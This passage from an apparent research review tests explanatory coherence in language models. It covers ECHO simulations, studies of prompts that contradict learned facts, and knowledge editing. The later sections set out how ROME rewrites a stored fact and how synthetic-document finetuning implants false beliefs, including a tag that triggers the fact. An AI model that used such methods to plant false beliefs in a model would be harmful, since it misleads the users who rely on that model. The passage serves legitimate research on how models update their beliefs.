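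2. Spread. When a model changes its mind about a proposition, its answers also change about whatever explains that proposition and whatever the proposition explains. In ECHO, accepting the sprinkler made the wet street less acceptable because it weakened the case for rain. The prediction fails if changes pass only from causes to effects, or if neighbouring propositions change no more than unrelated ones.

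3. Replacement. A retracted explanation loses most of its hold only when another explanation takes its place. People likewise prefer explaining an awkward fact to simply dropping a belief. The prediction fails if a retraction works as well alone as it does with an alternative.

4. Surviving support. A conclusion outlasts the loss of one support if the others are sufficient. In ECHO, a hypothesis that loses one of its two observations falls from 0.46 to 0.29 but is still accepted. The prediction fails if a model drops the conclusion as soon as one of several good reasons fails, or holds it just as firmly after they all have.

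5. Backward influence. The conclusion a model reaches changes how it rates the evidence, as it did for the students who judged the libel case. The prediction fails if a new fact reverses the model's verdict but its ratings of unrelated evidence stay the same.

6. Order. The order in which a model receives information matters only if the network has more than one stable state. Schank and Ranney's readers showed no reliable effect of order. The prediction fails if order regularly changes the answer in cases where the network has only one stable state.

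The prediction about replacement can be made more exact. Suppose a window is broken and someone heard a bang. A neighbour suggests that a boy threw a stone, which would explain both. She later says that it wasn't the boy. We can enter her denial in ECHO as a report that contradicts the stone hypothesis and has the same evidence link as any other observation. The alternative is that a bird flew into the window, which would also explain both the damage and the bang. ECHO then gives the stone hypothesis these activations:

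| | No alternative | Bird as alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No denial | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Denial | 0.32 | −0.35 |

The denial alone lowers the activation of the stone explanation by 0.14, and adding the bird explanation alone lowers it by 0.12. Together they lower it by 0.81, because the denial breaks the tie between the two explanations and the bird explanation then suppresses the stone explanation. A researcher can run the same four versions with a language model and check whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. The exact sizes matter less, since they depend on the default weights. In the table, the neighbour denies her claim. If she only withdraws it, without saying it was false, there is no contradicting report to add, and ECHO leaves the stone explanation at 0.46.

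The prediction about order also depends on the weights. Suppose the only observation is the broken window, and we let ECHO settle on the stone before adding the bird. With the default inhibition of −0.06, the two explanations tie at an activation of 0.17, whichever we add first. With a stronger inhibition of −0.10, there are two stable states, and ECHO accepts the explanation added first, at 0.55, and rejects the other, at −0.42. Researchers therefore have to fix the weights before testing for order effects. Otherwise, they could attribute any effect to a second stable state.

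Three of these predictions also hold for a Bayesian reasoner, which would favour hypotheses that explain more, adjust related beliefs in both directions and keep a conclusion that still has good support. Passing those tests would show that a model connects its beliefs, but not whether it does so by coherence or by probability. Backward influence on evidence otherwise unrelated to the new fact is more distinctive of coherence.

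### Rival accounts of why a model changes its answer

A model might change its answer for much simpler reasons than coherence. It might repeat whatever it read last, give the answer that was most common in its training text, follow whichever source looks most official, or agree with the user. There is already evidence for some of these tendencies. Krestnikov cites earlier studies which found that models' accuracy on a fact depends on how many documents mention it, and that when texts conflict, models tend to follow the more formal one.

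| Rival | What decides the answer | How to separate it from coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | Which statement came last | Reverse the order |
| Frequency in training | How often the claim appeared | Invent the people and events |
| Cues of authority | How official the source looks | Give the same words to another source |
| Deference to the user | What the user seems to want | Have the user object with and without an explanation |

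Frequency is hard to separate from coherence in real cases, because a common claim usually appears alongside text that explains it. "Smoking causes cancer" is frequent, well supported and connected to many other claims in a model's training data. If the model still affirms it when given a document that denies it, any of these could be the reason. With an invented chemical and disease, the researcher controls all the text the model receives about the connection.

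The effect of authority is harder to test, because trusting an expert can be coherent. For example, the fact that a doctor examined the patient helps explain why the doctor's report is accurate. A fair test should therefore use cues that have no bearing on accuracy, such as a letterhead or a formal tone. If these cues change the language model's beliefs as much as the examination does, the model is responding to how authoritative the source looks.

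A language model that only defers to the user should be as likely to change its answer after "I think you're wrong" as after an objection that explains the evidence better, while one that updates toward coherence should be more likely to change it after the better explanation. A model can do both, so a test should compare how much each tendency contributes.

With language models, researchers can also keep earlier answers from affecting later ones, which they can't do with people. Holyoak and Simon had to ask the same students for ratings before and after the verdict. If a model's earlier ratings stay in its context, it can copy them and appear more stable than it is. Researchers can avoid this by asking each question in a separate conversation.

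### Writing down a model's network

In Thagard's historical cases, a person had to list the propositions and links for ECHO. Language models can now produce such lists themselves.

Huntsman and Thomas tested whether language models can identify the links when the right answer is known. They generated 76 networks of 5 to 23 propositions and wrote statements to match each network. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", which is consistent with "the kitchen is bright". The test itself used abstract labels instead of rooms. From a single prompt, a model had to label every pair of statements as consistent, inconsistent or unrelated. They scored the answers with micro F1, for which 1 is perfect.

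OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 on sparse networks, which have few links, and 0.69 on dense ones, which have many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 and 0.60, and GPT-4o scored 0.76 and 0.50. The sparse scores are less impressive than they look because about 80% of the pairs in a typical sparse network are unrelated. If the score counts all three labels equally, as Huntsman and Thomas's description suggests, a model could get about 0.80 by calling every pair unrelated. The dense networks are a better test, and even the best of these models made many mistakes on them. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models would probably do better.

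The benchmark also leaves out explanation. Two statements about the kitchen count as consistent if they don't conflict, even if neither is a reason for the other. This omission matters in Huntsman and Thomas's comparison of GPT-4 with a network that Thagard built by hand in 1992. Thagard had modelled the decision facing the captain of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. GPT-4 rated the same 36 pairs of propositions for consistency. Huntsman and Thomas judged its ratings better than Thagard's in the four cases where the two sets of ratings differed most, and called its performance "superhuman".

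One of the four pairs was "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off". Thagard had given them a negative link, although they are plainly compatible. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, acknowledges that Thagard knew this and treated them as inconsistent "for technical reasons". In Thagard's theory, compatible hypotheses can still compete to explain the same evidence. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about consistency, but building a network for ECHO requires asking whether the hypotheses compete.

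Huntsman's 2025 paper then turns to real arguments. One language model extracts the main propositions from a transcript, another rates the links between them many times, and a solver uses the median ratings to find the most coherent division. An early version, partly done by hand, analysed the February 2025 meeting between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Six propositions concerned how to end the war in Ukraine. The best division separated three in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire from three about Russia's record of breaking agreements. A division's score is minus the total weight of the links between its two sides, which ranks divisions in the same order as Thagard and Verbeurgt's W. The best division had three links of −1 and three of 0.5 between its sides, so its score was 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

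The score is the same whichever side we accept. Huntsman chose between them by treating one of the propositions about Russia's record as an observation, so a person still had to apply data priority. In another example, from Thucydides' dialogue between the Athenians and the Melians, the method grouped the Athenians' warning that hope is unreliable with the Melians' statement that war offers them hope. Huntsman takes this to mean that the warning really supports the Melians. A simpler reading is that the language model linked the two statements because both are about hope.

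In a belief graph, the links are the model's own explanations. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces REFLEX, a system built around a language model with 11 billion weights. For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for reasons the answer might be true, then for reasons behind those reasons. It also queries the model on whether it believes each statement and each step from reasons to conclusion, and it adds the negation of every statement. The resulting graphs average more than 350 nodes per question.

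The model often gave contradictory answers, such as that spiders give live birth and that they don't. REFLEX uses a solver to remove such conflicts with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for reversing a belief or breaking a rule depends on the model's confidence in it. An earlier system, BeliefBank (2021), used a similar solver, but people had to write its rules.

Kassner and colleagues took the rules whose premises the model accepted and measured consistency as the share whose conclusions it also accepted. On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 85.7–88.2% to 95.9–96.6%, which is unsurprising because the solver is meant to reduce conflicts. The greater consistency made answers easier to trace to reasons, but accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, from 74.0% to 75.0%. Of 50 wrong answers the researchers examined, about 30% involved a missing rule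 and another 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

The starting figures are more relevant to the prediction about spread. Even when the model accepted the reasons it had produced, it rejected the conclusion about one time in eight. The solver made the repairs without changing the model's weights, so REFLEX shows what a more consistent set of answers would look like rather than how a model revises its own answers. The model is also old, and its error rate may not apply to current models.

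REFLEX's graphs also differ from ECHO's networks in that a conclusion gives no support to its premises. For example, one rule is that if mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal, then giraffes give live birth. If we accept that giraffes give live birth, the rule holds whether or not a giraffe is a mammal. To test explanatory coherence, a researcher could keep the statements from a belief graph but would have to replace the rules with ECHO's symmetric links.

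Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, asked whether features of an explanation reveal which answer is right. GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 each wrote an explanation for both possible answers to questions about causes and effects. The researchers' program, IBE-Eval, then scored the explanations on four criteria:

- consistency: whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the explanation
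- parsimony: how few steps and new concepts the explanation needs
- coherence: how strongly each "if" clause supports its "then" clause, on average
- uncertainty: how much the explanation uses words such as "probably"

The combined score picked the right answer 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its correlation with human judgments was 0.64, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 when that model was asked to choose between the explanations. For GPT-3.5's explanations on the older question set, hedging alone picked the right answer 70% of the time, so part of the success comes from models hedging when they defend a weak answer. The criterion called coherence, which alone was right 56% to 66% of the time, examines each step separately, whereas Thagard's theory concerns how a whole set of propositions fits together.

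Logical consistency alone gave only 51% to 55%, because the models wrote valid arguments for wrong answers, by adding premises, about as often as for right ones. These models date from 2023 or earlier, but a stronger model may be even better at defending a wrong answer.

If a language model lists the links in its own network after it has reached a conclusion, it may supply whatever links would support it. Researchers should therefore collect the model's links before the test, in separate conversations that don't mention the new information, and compare them with links that people have drawn for the same case. Before testing the model, they can run ECHO on each list and record which answers it predicts will rise or fall.

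## Conflicting contexts: when the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Suppose a language model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, and a document in its prompt names a different city. If language models update towards coherence, they should accept the new claim more readily when it fits with and explains other things they accept, and the order in which they read several documents should seldom matter. Many experiments since 2021 have given models prompts that contradict what they learned, but few were designed to test coherence.

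### Three kinds of conflict

In a context-memory conflict, the text in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two passages in the prompt contradict each other. A model's parametric knowledge can also contradict itself, mainly because its training data was inconsistent, and the model then answers similar questions differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) calls this intra-memory conflict and finds very few earlier studies of it.

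Whether a document conflicts with what a model learned depends on the model, so *ReCon* (2026) first has each model answer every question without a document. It also sorts conflicts by cause: false information, facts that have changed, and words with more than one meaning. Only false information forces a choice between the document and the learned answer. If the document is newer than the training data, or concerns another person with the same name, a reader who notices this can accept both.

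Most studies measure stubbornness with the memorization ratio. If a model gives its learned answer in a proportion p_o of cases and the document's answer in a proportion p_s, then

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

If a model gives the learned answer 30% of the time, the document's answer 50% and something else 20%, its ratio is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can mean that the model relied on the document or that it never learned the answer.

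### Swapped names and written passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. In one edited passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. Given this passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a T5 model they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage still answered Germany.

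Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reported nearly the opposite. They had ChatGPT write a whole new passage supporting each wrong answer. In one passage, Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, the government's website lists it as the capital, and the royal palace is there. Chat models shown only such passages usually gave the wrong answer.

According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept the learned answer about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the second. The 96% is consistent with ChatGPT's memorization ratio of 3.7% when it read two passages supporting the wrong answer. The results behind the 47% vary widely. Longpre and colleagues' main model had a ratio of 29.5% on questions it had trained on, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers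 had not appeared in training. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

Training explains part of this resistance to the prompt. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another for models trained with many passages per question. In ECHO's terms, training seems to set the strength of the link between documents and the evidence unit, so a model trained mostly on useless passages learns to ignore them.

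But Xie and colleagues also tried name-swapping on the chat models in their study, and many of those models still gave the learned answer. One edited passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington. Swapping one name left the rest of the passage supporting the original answer, whereas every detail in a newly written passage supports the new answer.

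ECHO treats the two kinds of passage very differently. Suppose the learned answer, Washington, explains one fact the model has learned, and London explains why the passage names London. We enter that fact and the passage's mention of London as observations, make the two answers contradict each other and use the default settings. Both answers then have an activation of 0.16. If the passage also mentions the Washington Monument, which only Washington explains, Washington rises to 0.55 and London falls to −0.26. If the passage instead contains a detail that only London explains, the two values are reversed. One detail therefore decides which answer ECHO accepts, so prediction 1 correctly gives the direction of Xie and colleagues' result.

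### Explanation, fluency or length

The written passages differed from the edited ones in several ways. Bad grammar is unlikely to explain the difference, at least in Longpre and colleagues' study. Human judges in that study found the swapped name grammatical in 84% of the passages they checked, compared with 98% for the originals.

Current models don't need an explanation to follow a document, either. Jeripity Venkata gave five models a single sentence that asserted a wrong answer, such as the wrong director of a film, with no supporting detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, so an explanation could hardly raise these rates. Together with Xie and colleagues' results, this suggests that clashing details made the edited passages less persuasive by more than supporting details made the written ones more persuasive. However, the two studies used different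 models, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that he didn't vary the quality of the evidence.

Supporting detail matters more when the prompt also contains a passage for a competing answer. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its learned answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and it chose the wrong answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the passage for the wrong answer down to the bare answer, ChatGPT chose it only 18.8% of the time. Cutting down the passage for the learned answer made almost no difference; ChatGPT chose that answer 42.7% of the time before and 43.9% after. We would expect this if the learned answer already has support in memory while the wrong answer depends on the passage for support. But cutting a passage removes both length and detail, so these results can't separate their effects.

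In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested whether 31 models with up to 32 billion weights answer from the prompt or from what they learned when the two conflict. In the basic prompt, they stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Replacing the statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to answer from the prompt, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

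Adding 128 tokens about plant cells after the statement had no such consistent effect. With the added text, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights answered from the prompt 93% of the time, up from 29%. But the rate fell by 28 points in one Qwen3 model and by 39 points in one Ministral-3 model. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of a coherent passage, although irrelevant text can produce the same result in some models.

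Repetition is another possible explanation, because a passage that elaborates a claim usually states it more than once. Stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model answer from the prompt 85% to 97% of the time. ECHO has one unit per proposition, so repeating a sentence should not change its result. We could enter the copy as a second observation, which would raise London to 0.55, just as a supporting detail does, but that would treat one source repeating itself as two independent sources.

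In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared explanation with repetition. They started with a plausible passage that contradicted the model's belief. In one version they added an explanation of why the passage disagreed with that belief, and in another they repeated the passage until it was about as long as the explained version. When they told models to answer only from the passage, repetition helped at least as much as explanation. When they told models to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, explanation drew the models away from their own answers more than repetition did.

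The second result is the best evidence here that explanation has an effect of its own. An explanation may change what the model treats as true, while repeating a passage may only clarify what it says. However, most of the six models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues emphasise how well repetition worked.

### Following a document without believing it

A model that gives a document's answer may simply be doing the task the prompt seems to set. People do this too, as when a student answers a comprehension question about a story. Jeripity Venkata's study shows how much the apparent task matters. He used 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books, and a set of 100 for the two conditions in which he told the model which source to use. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false sentence.

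| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

These conditions correspond to his three "regimes". With one document and no earlier answer, he expects the document's quality to matter most. Once the model has stated its own answer, he expects the result to depend on how well it knows the fact. In the third regime, the instruction specifies which source to use and outweighs everything else. The last two columns support him on the third regime, since the sentence was the same in both and Claude went from always following it to rarely following it.

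How well the models knew a fact began to affect their answers after they had committed themselves. Claude followed the sentence 95.3% of the time for obscure subjects and 71.7% for famous ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 94.6% and 71.0%. Across the five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%. A coherence model predicts that firmly held beliefs will be harder to change, but so does any other sensible model.

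Committing to an answer may also matter less than the table suggests, because the prompt in that condition included the words "New source disagrees", which were missing when the sentence appeared alone. When Jeripity Venkata reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer without those words or a separate turn of conversation, the model still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time.

Telling a model to use its own knowledge comes closest to asking what it believes. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this instruction and measured how often it gave the answer it had held before reading a passage. It did so 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it. They counted a passage as plausible if it was consistent with common sense and basic logic. For example, it is plausible that Mars's gravity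 caused the grooves on its moon Phobos, but not that a dance party did.

This is a large effect in the direction prediction 1 requires, since the claim that fitted better with everything else displaced far more answers. Conflict alone did not cause the difference, because both passages contradicted what the model had learned. But a claim can be plausible for reasons other than what it explains. Mars's gravity is a good candidate partly because it would explain the grooves and partly because such causes are more common than dance parties.

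The design also favoured the plausible passages. Sun and colleagues took them from existing collections of questions with two or more acceptable answers, so many of them supported a defensible answer. GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by corrupting other passages. GPT-5.2 failed to follow the instruction, but it may have been right to change its answer on some questions. GPT-5.5 resisted much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the document was a single sentence and the prompt warned that it might contain errors.

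When a task doesn't involve judging what is true, a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned can have almost no effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models described data in words. False data lowered the ratings of their descriptions by only 0.05 on a scale of 1 to 5 when the judge was the language model that best matched human raters. With another judge, the effect was three or four times as large.

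A study of programming found the opposite. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told small Llama 3 models that a Python function they had just used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models kept using it in the great majority of cases. They were least likely to stop when the prompt declared an operator deprecated, which almost never happens in Python. That fits prediction 1, but naming a replacement for the function made the models less likely to write correct programs, whereas it would have helped a person.

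### Facts that change

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that models were harder to persuade about changeable facts than about facts that never change. We might expect the opposite, because a change in the world can explain both the new information and the model's outdated answer, as an election would if a document named a new prime minister. In her group's study, changeability was the most consistent predictor of resistance, ahead of how famous the subject was. In Jeripity Venkata's questions, which were mostly about fixed facts such as who directed a film, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference.

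Augenstein's result counts against prediction 1, unless models fail to come up with the explanation, which some evidence suggests they might. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that people readily invent a story to reconcile two contradictory statements. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models on the same task, with a language model judging the results. Only the GPT-5.6 models succeeded more than 55% of the time, and only when they reasoned first. The best of the others, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 54%. A model that can't produce a reconciling explanation when asked is unlikely to rely on one when reading.

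Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate the problem. Her group examined documents that people would retrieve to check a claim, and found that such conflicts were rare and models rejected the documents less often than in artificial tests.

### Passages that disagree, and their order

Xie and colleagues found that models kept the learned answer much more often when given one passage for it and one against it than when given only opposing passages. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 8.9% with two opposing passages and 65.4% with one on each side, where it reached about 80% for the most famous subjects. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the learned answer had support from both memory and a passage, while its rival had support from only a passage. If we enter memory and each passage as one observation each, ECHO accepts the learned answer at 0.55 and rejects its rival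 at −0.26. A Bayesian reasoner who trusted its memory would also prefer the learned answer.

ChatGPT's ratio rose from 30.0% when one passage supported the learned answer and two contradicted it to 86.2% when two supported it and one contradicted it. ChatGPT may have been sensibly treating the passages as independent evidence. It could equally have been choosing whichever answer appeared most often, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

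Another test by Xie and colleagues is harder to reconcile with coherence. For questions that required several facts, they split the evidence for ChatGPT's preferred answer into separate pieces, one for each fact, and left the evidence for the other answer as a single passage. ChatGPT switched to the other answer in 38.2% of cases. Splitting the evidence would not change the propositions in a coherence network or the links between them.

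Prediction 6 concerns order. The table gives the memorization ratio, in percent, when the passage supporting the learned answer came first and when it came second. PopQA asks about single facts, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Model | PopQA, first | PopQA, second | StrategyQA, first | StrategyQA, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 42.2 |
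| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 70.5 |
| PaLM2 | 38.6 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 76.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

ChatGPT favoured the passage that came first, while PaLM2 strongly favoured the last one, as did Llama2-7B on PopQA. Order hardly affected GPT-4. ECHO could produce ChatGPT's pattern if inhibition were strong enough, but not PaLM2's, because a second stable state never gives the later passage an advantage, so recency explains PaLM2's pattern better.

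Prediction 6 therefore fails for at least some models from 2023 and holds fairly well for GPT-4, the strongest of the four. The test is loose because nobody worked out in advance which questions had more than one stable state. It is worth repeating with current models.

Fouilhé and colleagues found effects of position that recency can't explain. When a false statement about a country's capital came before the text about plant cells, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights gave the false capital 92.5% of the time. When they moved the false statement directly before the question, the model gave the false capital only 40.7% of the time. Wording had even larger effects. Qwen3-14B never gave the learned capital when the prompt ended with a plain question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name.

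Neither change gives the model any new evidence about capitals. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the formatting that chat models expect, so a likely explanation is that the models were predicting how the text would continue. Someone who writes "of course" is probably about to state common knowledge. In the smallest Pythia model, changing "is London" to "is not London" had little effect on the answer, which suggests the model was largely copying the name. The same change lowered the rate by 42 points in the largest Pythia model.

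### Where the choice happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which work separately. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues found in 2024, as described by Sun and colleagues, that some heads mainly carry information from the prompt and others mainly carry learned facts. Switching off or adjusting particular heads changed which source the model used. This looks a little like ECHO, with two competing answers that can each suppress the other.

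Attention heads may not have fixed roles. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Gaotang Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that a head could switch roles after a slight change in the conflict. The effect of changing several heads together also did not always equal the sum of their separate effects. Bae and colleagues found that the words Llama 3 models attended to did not always match their answers.

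Other methods show roughly where in the network the choice appears. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the numbers at each layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. The gap between the learned and the prompted answer became clear only in the second half of the network. Bae and colleagues trained probes to tell which source a model was using, and these were also most accurate in later layers. But the probes read the network as it produced the first token of its answer, so they may have detected the answer itself rather than a conflict. Probes trained on factual questions and tested on code generally had an accuracy near 50%, which is chance, though accuracy reached 80.65% in one part of the largest model.

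These studies compare two possible answers. A coherence shift would also change the model's confidence in the evidence, such as the claim that the Washington Monument is in the capital. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to track those claims through the layers as well.

### How many peers it takes

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) explicitly attribute belief change in language models to coherence. They told Qwen2.5-3B how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked it to reply "ADOPT" or "DECLINE". They read the probability of adopting directly from the model's output, and defined the threshold as the number of peers at which that probability reached 50%.

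For a plausible temperature, the threshold was 3 if the peers were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Less plausible temperatures needed more support. A model described as credulous adopted claims after one endorsement, while one described as hardened never adopted them.

The prompt probably produced some of the model's sensitivity to the number of peers, their reliability and the plausibility of the claim. It cast the model as Morgan, "a reasonable person" who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, "unless it is clearly false". A model that follows this description will show that sensitivity whether or not coherence affects its other responses.

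Banerjee and Moghaddas's better evidence comes from changing the background in the prompt. The model needed far more peers to accept a temperature of 22°C after the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap than under normal conditions. For claims about commuting times, news of gridlock lowered the number of peers needed for long journeys and raised it for short ones. Each claim stayed the same while the background changed, so the model was responding to how well the claim fitted the background.

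Gridlock explains a long journey, so the result is consistent with explanatory coherence. But gridlock also makes a long journey more probable, and the experiment doesn't separate explanation from probability. A stricter test could compare two pieces of background that make the claim equally probable, only one of which explains it. For example, the prompt might mention either a crash on the motorway, which would explain a long journey, or a reliable navigation app that merely predicts one.

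They also argue that plausibility, reliability and personality all act through a single dimension of coherence. They measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three levels of each factor, and arranged them in a table with a row for each level of plausibility and a column for each combination of reliability and personality. After subtracting each row's average, they found that a single pattern shared by the rows accounted for 98% of the remaining variance. A model that added the three effects also predicted the thresholds well, with an R² of 92%.

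The 98% is much less informative than it sounds. Suppose the three effects have nothing to do with each other and simply add:

threshold = constant + claim effect + source effect + personality effect.

Subtracting each row's average removes the claim effect and leaves the same nine numbers in all three rows, so one pattern accounts for 100% of the variance. Any additive table would pass this test, even if the three effects came from three separate mechanisms. With only three rows, there could be at most three patterns anyway. The result shows that the source and personality had similar effects at each level of plausibility, but it can't show that plausibility belongs to the same dimension.

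The additive fit is awkward for ECHO, in which effects often depend on one another. In the broken-window example, a denial and an alternative explanation together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The comparison is indirect, because thresholds are measured in numbers of peers and activations are not. Still, weighing each factor separately would explain these thresholds about as well as a network that settles. The additive model did worse for Mistral-7B, at 80%, partly because Mistral-7B almost always rejected unreliable sources. Both language models are small by current standards, and both had to answer in one word without reasoning.

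Finally, Banerjee and Moghaddas connected 30 copies of the model in a network, where each copy could see how many of its neighbours held the belief. They kept adding agents that never gave up the belief. Once it had spread to every copy, they removed those agents' influence, and the consensus remained. For an implausible claim, establishing the belief took much more pressure than keeping it.

This system does have two stable states, and whether a belief survives depends on its history. But the stability comes from the group, and a single model's other beliefs need not play any part. Once everyone believes the claim, all of each agent's neighbours endorse it, which would be enough to persuade most agents even if they were hearing it for the first time.

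## Knowledge edits: whether changing one fact changes the facts around it

A change to a model's weights applies to every prompt, unlike a document included in one prompt. According to prediction 2, the change should also spread to the model's beliefs about the causes and consequences of the new fact. Researchers mainly replace facts either by calculating a small adjustment to particular weights or by training the model on many documents that treat the new fact as true.

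### How a direct edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they saved all the internal numbers. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the saved numbers at one layer and one token. If the model answered "Seattle" again, the restored numbers carried the fact.

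Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, which works on one token at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring a feedforward part alone recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

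Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feedforward layer in the middle of the network as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that stands for a subject. Its value is a list from which later layers can read the subject's properties. A matrix of weights W turns each key into its value, so Wk = v. ROME replaces one value in three steps:

1. Find the key k*. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name, and average the numbers inside the layer at the last token.
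2. Find the new value v*. Search for numbers that make the model give the new answer when they replace the layer's output. A penalty keeps its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

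W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here v* − Wk* is the difference between the new value and the old one, and C summarises the existing keys. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

In a toy example of what C does, each key has two numbers and each value has one, with 0 for Paris and 1 for Rome. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), and both have the value 0. Adding the tower's own key to W would change the tower's value to 1 but also move the Louvre's to 0.6. With both keys in C, ROME instead adds (1, −0.75), which changes the tower's value to 1 and leaves the Louvre's at 0.

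This equation has no term for explanation. An edit spreads to another subject if the two keys are similar, and ROME is designed to prevent even that. Any sensible changes to related facts must come from later layers processing the new value. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the edited prompt 99.8% of the time on a standard test. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in one direction, from the subject to its property, so editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not necessarily make it include the Space Needle when listing Paris landmarks.

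### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning gives the model far more to learn from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. In one example, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model uses this description to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and then revises each one. The researchers add 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict all this text, much as in pre-training.

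Without the web pages, the trained model's output includes the implanted fact in conversations that have little to do with it. A short tag at the start of each synthetic document also helps, because the model learns to output the fact mainly after the tag.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Suppose an editor makes a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Some other answers should then change, for different reasons:

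| Changes by logic | Changes by explanation | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Italy | You can see the Colosseum from the top | The tower is made of iron |
| The tower is not in Paris | Tourists in Paris don't queue for it | The Louvre is in Paris |
| Rome has an iron tower | The 1889 fair in Paris is not why it stands where it does | Rome is the capital of Italy |

The explanatory changes are the hardest to settle because the edit doesn't specify how the tower came to be in Rome. Workers may have moved it, or the fair may have taken place there.

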